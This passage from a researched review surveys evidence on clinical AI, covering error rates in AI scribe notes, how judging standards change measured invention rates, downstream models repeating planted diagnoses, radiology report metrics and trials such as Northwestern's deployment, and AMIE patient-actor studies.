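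In that final system, only 0.4% of claims were unsupported, but errors look much more common when counted by note. If a note makes 40 claims and errors are independent, a rate of 0.25% per claim means that about one note in ten contains at least one unsupported claim. At the better baseline's rate of 5.1%, almost nine in ten would.

### Errors in the notes of commercial scribes

In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own consultations with real patients (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The doctors found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused something that was really said, such as by recording a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

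Most of these errors were minor. But 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers and judged severity by their own standards. They usually rated the drafts within a few hours but didn't compare them with a transcript, so they may have missed omissions of details they had forgotten themselves.

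Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did have transcripts for *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Most were recordings or transcripts of simulated visits, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. They used an AI model to search the notes for possible errors, then used two models from different companies to try to refute each important one.

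At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital might supply the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates from the count reduces the figure to 24.8%.

Errors were concentrated in allergies, medicines and invented patient identities. Two of the three products also included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor says that an examination would normally come next but isn't possible, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A reader would assume that the doctor had seen the rash.

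Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions, because the doctor has to remember what is missing instead of recognising something false on the page. To reduce omissions, Hossain and colleagues listed the medical concepts in the transcript and had a model add any that the draft had missed. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the share of the therapists' transcript-supported statements that appeared in the note from 64.1% to 68.7%. But across three models, a judging model found transcript support for only 75% of the added claims. It may have wrongly rejected some of the rest, but filling gaps this way can evidently introduce inventions too.

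How AI scribes compare with human note-takers depends heavily on the conditions. UW Medicine describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the clinicians' notes higher in every case. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that, with background noise, clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. When the speakers wore masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Each recording also covered a different complaint, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

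*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the reverse in 18 pairs of outpatient notes, where the scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. Clinicians may take more care when writing notes for a study than in a busy clinic, which could explain why the two comparisons disagree.

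There is even less evidence on accents. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the Veterans Health Administration's five visits included accented speech, but two visits are too few to distinguish the effect of an accent from that of the case. One of the three realistic recordings in the Beyond Transcription Challenge had a speaker with a strong accent. Dkhissi and colleagues' Concept F1 fell from 0.501 on synthetic speech to 0.425 on those three recordings, while the top score hardly changed. A hospital whose patients speak with many accents would need to test a scribe on its own recordings.

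### When an inference counts as an invention

Suppose the 67-year-old's doctor asks about her breathing and orders an ultrasound scan of her heart, but never names a diagnosis or mentions listening to her chest. The scribe's draft contains the five statements below. A literal judge accepts only what somebody said, while a more lenient one also accepts medical rewording and reasonable inference.

| Statement in the draft | Literal judge | Judge that accepts inference |
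|---|---|---|
| Sleeps propped on three pillows | Supported | Supported |
| Orthopnoea (breathlessness when lying flat) | Invented | Supported |
| Likely heart failure | Invented | Supported |
| In no acute distress | Invented | Supported, if her vital signs are normal |
| Crackles at both lung bases | Invented | Probably invented |

The same note has an invention rate of 80% by one standard and perhaps 20% by the other. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, using machine-written notes from 100 consultations. An AI judge applying a literal standard counted 35.2% of claims as invented. When the researchers told the judge to accept rewording and reasonable inference and let it look up medical terms, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

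Vachhani and colleagues conclude that literal judges penalise good medical writing, and the example of orthopnoea supports them. A note that used only the speakers' own medical terms would be a poor one. But the lenient judge and the human annotators may have flagged different claims, even though their averages are similar. The researchers also work for a vendor, which has an interest in the lower figure.

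Their standard can also hide errors, because their instructions let the judge accept a stock phrase such as "in no acute distress" when the vital signs are normal. The 67-year-old's pauses for breath would contradict that phrase, but the transcript omits them.

"Likely heart failure" is a sensible conclusion from the conversation, but the doctor may not have reached it, and a signed note would present it as the doctor's judgement. Vachhani and colleagues count a diagnosis as supported when a trained clinician would draw it from the symptoms, which shows that the diagnosis is reasonable but not that this doctor made it. A test could label such statements separately, as inferences for the doctor to confirm.

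Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of their notes again to measure how much their standard for errors affected the results. Using the same model and evidence, they confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict instruction was strict about what counts as an error, so it produced the lower rate, unlike the literal judge above. The share of those notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

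The measured error rate also depended on which model judged the notes. Under the same strict instruction, one model found errors in 27.8% of the notes and the other in 54.8%.

The published figure of 31.3% comes from the strict standard. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But the first doctor also thought that all nine rejected candidates in a sample were real errors. The panel had considered those nine important, so they aren't typical of everything it rejected. Still, the true rate is probably higher than 31.3% by most doctors' standards.

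Audits may also disagree about omissions because they count them differently. Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54–86% in the earlier audits they cite for comparison. But 15.4% of the notes in their audit had omissions, which is close to Taylor's 18%. A buyer comparing two scribes therefore needs error rates from the same judge, using the same instructions, on the same recordings.

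### Time saved, and time to check

AI scribes appear to save much more time in simulations than in trials. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the share of a simulated visit spent on documentation by 69.1%, from 36.3% to 11.2%.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Those offered a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without one (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those offered Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

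Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so these averages understate the effect in the visits where they did. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it would have cut the usual writing time in each by about a third. The trial measured accuracy only by asking doctors, who said they noticed clinically significant errors "occasionally".

In a Wisconsin trial, 66 practitioners started using a scribe from Abridge in three groups at different times. The main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment, and documentation time was secondary. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion fell, fulfilment did not rise significantly, and practitioners spent 0.36 hours less a day on documentation. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*,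 found that the saving in note-writing time was still 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, after they excluded extreme values. The apparent saving in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar exclusion.

The practitioners typically saw 50 patients a week, so saving 20 minutes a day over five working days comes to about two minutes per patient. This saving already accounts for any checking they did, but more careful checking would reduce it.

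Afshar and Baumann report a consent rate of 99.92%, with only 22 patients declining to be recorded. But 98.1% of the patients preferred to speak English, so the trial provides little evidence about consent or accuracy among people who prefer another language.

Larger observational data suggest a similarly modest time saving. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence for time savings as low in certainty, and its interval for the average effect includes the possibility of no saving.

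None of these trials measured how many of a scribe's errors remain after the doctor signs the note. Taylor's data on editing give only a hint. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Such light editing may have been reasonable, since doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, so the same scribe may leave more errors in some doctors' notes than in others'.

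### When another model reads the note

An error the doctor misses becomes part of the record. Suppose the 67-year-old asks whether she might have a blood clot in her lungs, and her doctor says it's very unlikely, but the scribe writes "pulmonary embolism not excluded". If she is admitted, a model that drafts her discharge summary will have that phrase in its input and no recording to check it against.

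Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how often one model repeats a possible diagnosis that another model has added to a patient's record. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection that predates AI scribes. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. A language model reworded one passage, then produced another version that also mentioned this diagnosis as a possibility. The two records were otherwise identical. A second model summarized the hospital stay from each record, and the researchers counted the cases in which the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

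The main reader, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that often accompany the illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do. The readers almost always kept the wording tentative, and at most 0.6% of summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed. Standard quality scores for the whole summary barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the problem.

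A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record had been altered, and agreed with the automated count in 22. But the clinician thought only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported, because some were reasonable given the rest of the record. The reader had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician expected five of these mentions to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample was deliberately split evenly between diagnoses the reader had repeated and those it had not, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

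The readers followed their instructions to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it, so it would be a little unfair to blame them. The two readers whose summaries were rated most accurate on the original records also repeated the planted diagnoses most often. Better readers may therefore make this problem worse, at least until they can tell when one sentence in the record has less evidence behind it than the others. The diagnosis is easiest to catch when the doctor reviews the draft, while the conversation is still fresh.

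Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of accurate but repetitive notes. They inserted machine-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of either text copied from earlier human notes or boilerplate.

When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, all seven readers wrote summaries that matched the doctor's own less closely if that text came from machine-written summaries than if it was copied from human notes. For the six readers whose claims the researchers checked, the share of claims that the doctor's summary supported fell by 2.2 to 5.0 percentage points. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the effect came from the content of the machine-written summaries, not their style.

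This effect is small, about half the variation between runs of the model. It also seems to come more from unnecessary claims than from false ones. The main reader's summaries grew longer, with about four more claims each, but the share of claims that contradicted the doctor's summary hardly changed. Claims that the doctor had left out counted as unsupported even if they were true.

The study covers only one step of the process. It added artificial notes to old intensive care records but did not put any summary back into the record for another model to read. The planted errors also usually used the diagnosis's formal name from a coding list, so real scribes' errors may look different.

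The previous section described a more direct danger, that a model given a false note may repeat the note instead of reporting what the X-ray shows. If a scribe writes "lungs clear" for an examination that never took place, that sentence could affect how a model reads the 67-year-old's next X-ray. A hospital can test its own tools by planting a few such sentences in copies of old records and counting how many reappear in its models' summaries and reports.

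## Judging radiology reports drafted by a model

Like a consultation note, a radiology report becomes part of the patient's record, but the radiologist who signs it can check each line of the draft against the X-ray on the screen. Checking takes time, and a draft that needs heavy correction may save none. A hospital therefore needs to know how often the drafts are wrong, and whether radiologists who start from them write reports faster without lowering the quality.

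### What a draft has to get right

For the 67-year-old, a good report would describe the shadowing (the finding), place it at both lung bases (the location), give its extent (the severity) and note that her lungs were clear fourteen months ago (the change). It would also mention what the radiologist looked for and did not see, such as a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse.

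A draft can be right about some of these and wrong about others. It can also be right by luck. If a model that received only today's film writes "unchanged", it has made up the comparison, even if the statement is true.

Many hospital X-rays also show tubes and lines, and doctors need to know whether each one is in the right place. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, a model trained on 3.1 million studies from the Mayo Clinic. Its developers had to create separate measures for the type of each tube or line, its position and whether it had moved since the last film.

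### Scoring the words or the findings

Developers often have thousands of drafts to score, so they use software to compare each one with the radiologist's report. A common measure, ROUGE-L, counts shared words:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of words in the two reports, and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Identical reports score 1.

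Suppose a radiologist writes, "There is new shadowing at the lung bases. There is a small right effusion. No pneumothorax." (An effusion is fluid around the lung.) The table shows how four invented drafts score against that report.

| Draft | ROUGE-L | Findings-Diagnosis score | Radiologist's grade, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no new shadowing at the lung bases. There is a small right effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.97 | No credit | 2 |
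| There is new shadowing at the lung bases. There is a small left effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.94 | Probably full credit | 3, or 2 if the side affects treatment |
| There is a small right effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.67 | Less credit, for the missing shadowing | 2 |
| Bibasal opacities have appeared since the previous film, with a little pleural fluid on the right. No pneumothorax. | 0.29 | Full credit, if the software knows the synonyms | 4 |

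ROUGE-L ranks the only fully correct draft last. It gives the highest score to a draft that reverses the main finding, because that draft differs from the reference report by a single word.

The third column shows how the same drafts would probably fare on a more clinical measure, the Findings-Diagnosis score from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. Software extracts the findings from the draft and the radiologist's report, notes whether each is present or absent, and matches them using a list of radiology synonyms. A draft that denies a finding the radiologist reported, or the reverse, gets no credit.

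The weakness in the second row exists because the software removes words for severity and side before matching, so it would probably not detect "left" in place of "right". A hospital that uses this score would need to check severity and side separately.

The technical report gives examples of both kinds of error. When the correct answer was a long description of wear in the neck bones, one model wrote only "Cervical spondylosis", which is right but scored zero on ROUGE-L. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, it scored 0.819, the same as an answer saying that the diagnosis could not be determined from the image. The Findings-Diagnosis score judged both answers correctly, but it marked another answer wrong for saying that a stent had slipped out of its original position when the expected word was "migrated".

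### How radiologists grade a draft

The last column of the table uses a scale from *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group based in Chicago, used it to rate reports. A report scores 4 if it covers all findings appropriately, 3 if only noncritical findings are wrong, 2 if a critical finding is wrong, and 1 if most of the report is wrong. A finding is critical if reporting it incorrectly would change what doctors do next.

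Another widely used scale is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology created so that radiologists could review each other's work. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable one. Reviewers add "a" if the miss doesn't matter clinically and "b" if it does, so 3b is the worst grade.

These grades depend on judgement. In Huang and colleagues' study, the reviewers all agreed on a report's accuracy grade only 61.4% of the time. So a grade for a model's draft means little unless the same reviewers also grade radiologists' own reports, without knowing which is which.

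### Normal films raise the average

MedVersa, a model from Harvard, uses a language model that either answers a request or passes it to a vision module, which might outline an organ. Zhou, Adithan and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation*, trained it on 13 million annotated examples. At first they judged its reports only by automated scores. On RadGraph, which compares extracted findings, MedVersa scored 28.0 and the much larger Med-PaLM M scored 26.7. That difference is weak evidence of whether a radiologist would sign either report.

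A revised version of the preprint added a comparison by radiologists. They judged MedVersa's reports at least as good as the human ones for 95% of normal studies and 71% of studies overall. (The version that *NEJM AI* published in 2026 gives different figures.)

The success rate was 95% for normal films but 71% overall, so it must have been lower for abnormal films. It would be 47% for abnormal films if half of all the films were normal, and about 61% if only 30% were. A stock paragraph is usually correct for a normal chest, so success on normal films is weak evidence that a model can describe disease.

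Sellergren and colleagues report MedGemma's results separately for normal and abnormal studies. Experts rated its reports equal or superior to the originals for 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. At those rates, the same model would average 64% in a clinic where 80% of films are normal and 51% in an intensive care unit where 10% are normal. The experts also thought that 81% of the reports would lead to the same or better clinical decisions, which leaves 19% that would lead to worse decisions if nobody corrected them.

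### Five models in an emergency department

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested models on patients more like the 67-year-old. The 478 patients had come to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing symptoms, and each had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five models drafted reports from the X-rays alone. Three chest radiologists graded the drafts and the hospital's original reports in random order, without being told who or what had written them.

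| Source of the report | Median length, words | Unacceptable, clinically significant misses (3b) | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Contains invented information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
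| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead, a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, did better than the radiologists. Two of the study's authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, though none of the three graders is. The radiologists also worked under unusual conditions for the last 14 months of the study, when a national strike by trainees left specialists covering emergency shifts on top of their normal work. Trainees had read most of the earlier films.

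The terse Korean style of reporting may also have counted against the radiologists, because a five-word report has no room for minor findings, which a grader might then mark as missed. MedGemma, by contrast, listed so many possibilities that graders rated its language the least clear. It had fewer unacceptable misses than the other three open models, but more than the radiologists. The length of its reports must also have made them easy to recognise, so the blinding was probably weaker than it sounds.

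The last column covers less than its heading suggests, because Lim and colleagues counted as invented only statements that no single frontal X-ray could have supported, such as a comparison with an earlier film or a mention of a phone call to the doctor. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax in a patient who had none, they counted that as a false positive instead.

The CT scans gave a reference standard that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. AIRead's reports mentioned 77.8% of the cases of lung shadowing visible on CT, but also reported shadowing in 29.4% of patients without it. Lingshu's reports mentioned only 16.3% of the cases and none of the nine pneumothoraxes. None of the models detected any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules, tiny scattered spots that can be a sign of tuberculosis, although X-rays often don't show these clearly.

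The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the comparison with radiologists, because all five models were given the same films under the same conditions. But none received the patient's history or an earlier film, and the researchers excluded patients whose original reports mentioned a comparison. The study therefore can't show how well a model describes change, or whether the history would have helped.

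### Harrison.Rad 1.5, with earlier films and the history

Harrison.Rad 1.5 can take both. It covers X-rays of the whole body and mammograms, and its developer, Harrison.ai, trained it on about 6.5 million studies. The company also wrote the technical report, designed the main score and built several of the tests. It says the model is not cleared for clinical use.

One of those tests simulates the exam that British radiologists take to qualify. It had 16 sheets, each with 25 abnormal X-rays, and a language model marked the answers. The strongest version, HR1.5+, which can use the company's other models, passed 62.5% of the sheets. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none.

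The comparison was not quite even. The company switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude to 100 tokens per answer, about 75 words, while Harrison.Rad 1.5 had 300. The general models scored far enough below the pass mark that these handicaps may not fully explain their results, but the size of the gap between them and Harrison.Rad 1.5 is uncertain. Newer general models have since replaced the ones tested.

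The company's own models did worse on an older form of the exam, in which about half the films are normal. HR1.5+ passed 15.7% of 70 sheets and the plain version passed 24.3%. The technical report attributes this to HR1.5+ giving detailed descriptions even when the film is normal. A hospital whose films are mostly normal might therefore prefer the plain version, even though it scores lower on abnormal ones.

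The choice of score mattered even more on ReXGradient, a public set of chest X-rays on which the models wrote full reports.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Findings-Diagnosis score | The same, judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR1.5+ | 0.179 | 43.1% | 73.0% |
| HR1.5 | 0.204 | 49.7% | 68.9% |
| CheXOne (reasoning version) | 0.281 | 47.1% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.243 | 50.5% | 61.0% |

A different model ranks first in each column. HR1.5+ ranked second to last among nine models on the company's main score, but first when a language model did the matching. The technical report attributes the low rank to the structured layout of many reference reports, which interferes with the automatic matching. This explanation is plausible but would be more convincing if radiologists had graded a sample of the same reports.

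The evidence on earlier films and clinical history consists of individual cases that the company chose. In one, a patient's lungs were full of metastases. Given only the film, HR1.5+ identified them, while the three general models suggested pneumonia. After her chemotherapy for a placental tumour was added to the prompt, Gemini and Claude changed their answer to metastases, but GPT-5.4 did not. In another case, with films from before and after two days of antibiotics, HR1.5+ correctly reported that the pneumonia had spread. Claude missed a large effusion in the same patient and described a nonexistent tube on each side.

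These cases show that the model can use such information. Measuring how often it does would require testing it on hundreds of patients, with and without the earlier film. Adding the contradictory histories from an earlier section would also be useful, because a model that names metastases when the history mentions cancer may do so even when the film shows pneumonia.

AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* describes a blinded comparison of the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, run by two outside organisations, Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology. The 113 participating radiologists made 2,840 evaluations of 117 reports. According to the technical report, they found the model's reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 79.6%. They therefore found radiologists' reports unacceptable about a fifth of the time, much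 as in Seoul.

### Northwestern's live deployment

All the tests described so far graded drafts that nobody was going to use. At Northwestern, radiologists edited the model's drafts and signed them as the reports for real patients. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported using drafts, between November 2023 and April 2024, with 11,980 they had reported before first using the model.

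The model was very small by current standards, with roughly 211 million parameters, but it was trained on 4.2 million of the hospital group's own studies. It drafted a report in about three seconds, usually before anyone opened the images.

It received clinical information as four lines of text:

- the name of a radiologist
- the type of X-ray
- the reason for the examination
- the type of the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part, and how long ago it was

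During training, the first line gave the name of whoever wrote the report, which would let the model learn individual styles. In use, the developers always entered one name for chest films and another for the rest, so that drafts had a uniform format. The input image had the earlier X-ray in its left half and the new one in its right half.

For the 67-year-old, the model would have received something like "shortness of breath", her old film and "within 61 weeks", but not the old report, her BNP or anything she said about pillows. Although the system combined images with text, it used only a small part of what the hospital knew about her.

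Huang and colleagues report in the supplement that removing the four lines made drafts noticeably worse. However, they tested this on the public MIMIC-CXR collection, where they describe setting the line for the examination's reason to "None". If they did so in this test, it shows the value of telling the model about the earlier film, but not the value of giving it the reason for the examination.

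### Where the 15.5% came from

Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds per film with a draft, compared with 189.2 seconds before. That is a reduction of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds.

This estimate gives considerable weight to radiologists who read few films. The supplement lists the times for all 22 radiologists, so readers can also work out the time saved per film.

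| Group | Films read with a draft | Average saving per film |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 radiologists | 11,980 | 18 seconds |
| Radiologist 2 | 2,993 | 59 seconds |
| The other 21 | 8,987 | 5 seconds |

One radiologist accounts for about four-fifths of the total time saved. Among the other 21 radiologists, 14 were faster with the drafts and seven were slower. The radiologist who read the most films saved less than 3 seconds per film. Huang and colleagues' main result held when they removed any one radiologist, because several who read few films saved one to three minutes on each. But a hospital planning its staffing should look at the saving per film, which was small for most of the films here.

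The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. Radiologists chose whether to load a draft, and they could have done so more often for simple films or when the draft looked good. The earlier films were consecutive, so they were not selected in this way. Matching by chest or non-chest X-ray would not remove that difference. Huang and colleagues also compared a similar group of radiologists who never used the model. That group's average time rose from 184 to 194 seconds over the same period, so a department-wide speed-up doesn't explain the result.

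Radiologists changed about 31 words for every 100 in the draft for a typical chest film, and about 63 for other films. Some edits were stylistic, but others changed the meaning, such as one about whether fluid in the lungs had improved or stayed the same.

Other radiologists graded 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy, and for chest films they rated the wording of the draft-based reports somewhat higher. Almost the same number of reports needed a later correction, 16 before and 17 after.

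That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the reports were equally safe. If 5% of the reports in each group of 400 had a critical error, the uncertainty in the difference would be about three percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a rise from 5% to 7%. The reviewers also graded different films in each group. In addition, a radiologist who sees a draft before reading an X-ray may accept the draft's mistakes, which a later section discusses.

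### Working out the pneumothorax alerts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify patients who needed urgent attention. Software searched each draft for mention of a pneumothorax, then used the patient's record to exclude those who had just had chest surgery or whose doctors already knew about the pneumothorax. This was a silent trial, so no clinician saw the alerts.

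The published sensitivity is 72.7% and the published specificity is 99.9%, measured over 97,651 X-rays. Only 33 showed the target, an unexpected pneumothorax that led a radiologist to contact the patient's doctors. A specificity of exactly 99.9% would mean about 98 false alarms among the other 97,618 X-rays, but the paper's own counts give a lower number.

| | Target pneumothorax | No target pneumothorax | Total |
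|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 54 | 78 |
| No alert | 9 | 97,564 | 97,573 |
| Total | 33 | 97,618 | 97,651 |

There were 54 false alarms, and the specificity was 99.94% before rounding. With a condition this rare, rounding away the second decimal place changes the implied number of false alarms by almost half.

Even so, only 24 of the 78 alerts (31%) were for the target. Another 32 were for a real pneumothorax that didn't meet the definition, though radiologists had called the patient's doctors about six of those anyway. In the remaining 22, the radiologist reported no pneumothorax. Alerts came about once a day across 12 hospitals, which seems a tolerable burden.

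The sensitivity is much less certain than the specificity because it is based on 33 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 56% to 85%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain. The count of misses also depends on the radiologists' reports, so a pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked could not count as a miss.

Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists contacted the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. In two cases the delay was far longer. An emergency department sent one patient home with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later. Doctors noticed the other patient's pneumothorax only after 11 hours, when the patient's oxygen level fell suddenly. Alerts might have prevented both delays, but a silent trial can't show whether anyone would have acted on them.

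### Trials with and without a draft

A better design has radiologists report the same images with and without a model's draft. *Astra* (2026) describes such a crossover study for a model that drafts CT reports. Each radiologist reported half the scans with drafts and half without, waited two weeks, and then swapped. Senior radiologists graded all the reports without knowing which had used a draft. In this design, radiologists don't choose when to use the model, but with 40 chest and 40 abdominal scans the study could detect only large differences in quality.

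How researchers measure time also matters. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending 26.25 minutes on a CT scan without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. That 50% saving is far larger than Northwestern's, but the radiologists estimated their own times outside daily work, and CT reports take much longer to write than X-ray reports. The developers describe the findings as preliminary perceptions.

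Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, ran a prospective trial at several Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists independently reported each new patient's chest X-ray, one starting from the model's draft and the other working without one. A senior radiologist then reviewed both and issued the final report. The model, Janus-Pro-CXR, has a billion parameters and can run on a laptop. It received no clinical history.

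The radiologists with drafts took an average of 119.4 seconds per report, 18.5% less than the 146.6 seconds taken by those without. Experts also gave the reports written with drafts a higher average quality score, 4.37 compared with 4.11. Those scores varied less, which suggests that the drafts may have helped mainly by preventing the worst reports. When five experts compared the two reports for each patient, a majority preferred the AI-assisted one in only 52.7% of cases.

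Both groups read films from the same patients, so easier films can't explain the difference. But different people worked with and without drafts, and differences between them may explain some of it. The results are also for junior radiologists, who presumably have more to gain from a draft than specialists.

Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of cases, compared with 36.4% for those without. Bai and colleagues treat this as a success, and it may be their most important result. They suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn an uncertain description into a definite diagnosis. That helps patients only if the diagnosis is right. If the extra cases were not pneumonia, the drafts led to more false diagnoses and perhaps to unnecessary antibiotics. The quality scores can't show whether the extra diagnoses were right, because the experts were judging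 the same ambiguous films. CT scans of even a hundred patients on whom the two radiologists disagreed would show which of them was usually right.

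## Testing models that question and examine patients

A radiologist can check a drafted report against the X-ray. A consultation is harder to check, because the model chooses the questions. If it never asks a 67-year-old patient how she sleeps, the transcript won't include the fact that she props herself up on three pillows, a possible sign of heart failure, and a doctor who reads it later may not realise that anything is missing. A tester therefore has to judge what the model asked and examined as well as what it concluded.

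Google's AMIE is the most useful example, because Google and its partners have tested several versions of it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used one with real patients. In the other three studies below, people acted as patients. (Google calls the version that Shah and colleagues tested "AI co-clinician", but it has much the same design.)

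| Study | What the model received | Patients | Doctors in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues | Typed chat, photographs, heart tracings, documents | Actors, 105 scenarios | Primary care physicians, typing |
| Shah and colleagues | Live sound and video | Junior doctors acting, 20 scenarios | Three physicians on video calls |
| Nagda and colleagues | Live sound and video | Actors, 100 scenarios | Ten primary care physicians on video calls |
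| Brodeur and colleagues | Typed chat only | 98 real patients | Whoever saw the patient at the clinic afterwards |

The versions that process sound and video have been tested only with people acting as patients. Real patients used a version that received only their typed messages and had no access to their health records.

### How a patient-actor study works

These studies copy the objective structured clinical examination, a practical exam for medical students. Clinicians write each case around a known diagnosis. The model and the human doctors assess the same patient in each case, and the model's mistakes harm no one.

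One of Nagda and colleagues' cases is a 38-year-old office worker who has had a dull stomach ache for a week. The diagnosis is gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, probably from the ibuprofen she takes for her knee. The actor playing her holds her upper abdomen as she talks and describes the ache right away, but mentions most other details only if asked. The 20-point checklist gives six points for history, such as asking about painkillers, and four for observation and examination, such as noticing where she points. The other ten are for reasoning, treatment and communication.

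### Typed chat with images and documents

In Saab and colleagues' 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 29 of 32 general criteria and on 7 of 9 criteria concerning the images and documents.

The physicians had to type too, which is not how they normally work. Saab and Freyberg (2025), in *AMIE gains vision*, defend the format by pointing out that messaging apps are popular and that some medical settings already use them. But a small pilot by Nagda and colleagues suggests that typing lowers doctors' scores substantially. Doctors scored 56% on the checklists when they typed, 67% when they spoke and 69% on video. AMIE scored 72% when typing, so it led doctors who typed by 17 points but doctors on video by only about 4.

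The pilot had 20 scenarios, and a language model did the grading, so these figures are rough. In the main study, the typed version of AMIE still led doctors on video by seven points, so the handicap probably explains only part of AMIE's earlier success.

The same caution applies to a text-based version that manages an illness over several visits, described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026). According to the study's peer review file, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), the study compared the system with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios.

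### Three agents at once

Patients on a video call expect an answer within a few seconds, but a model needs longer to reason carefully and study the video closely. Nagda and colleagues divided the work among three agents that run in parallel, built on Google's Gemini models.

- The Talker speaks to the patient. It uses little computation and looks at only the last five seconds of video, but it has the whole conversation and the latest notes from the other two agents.
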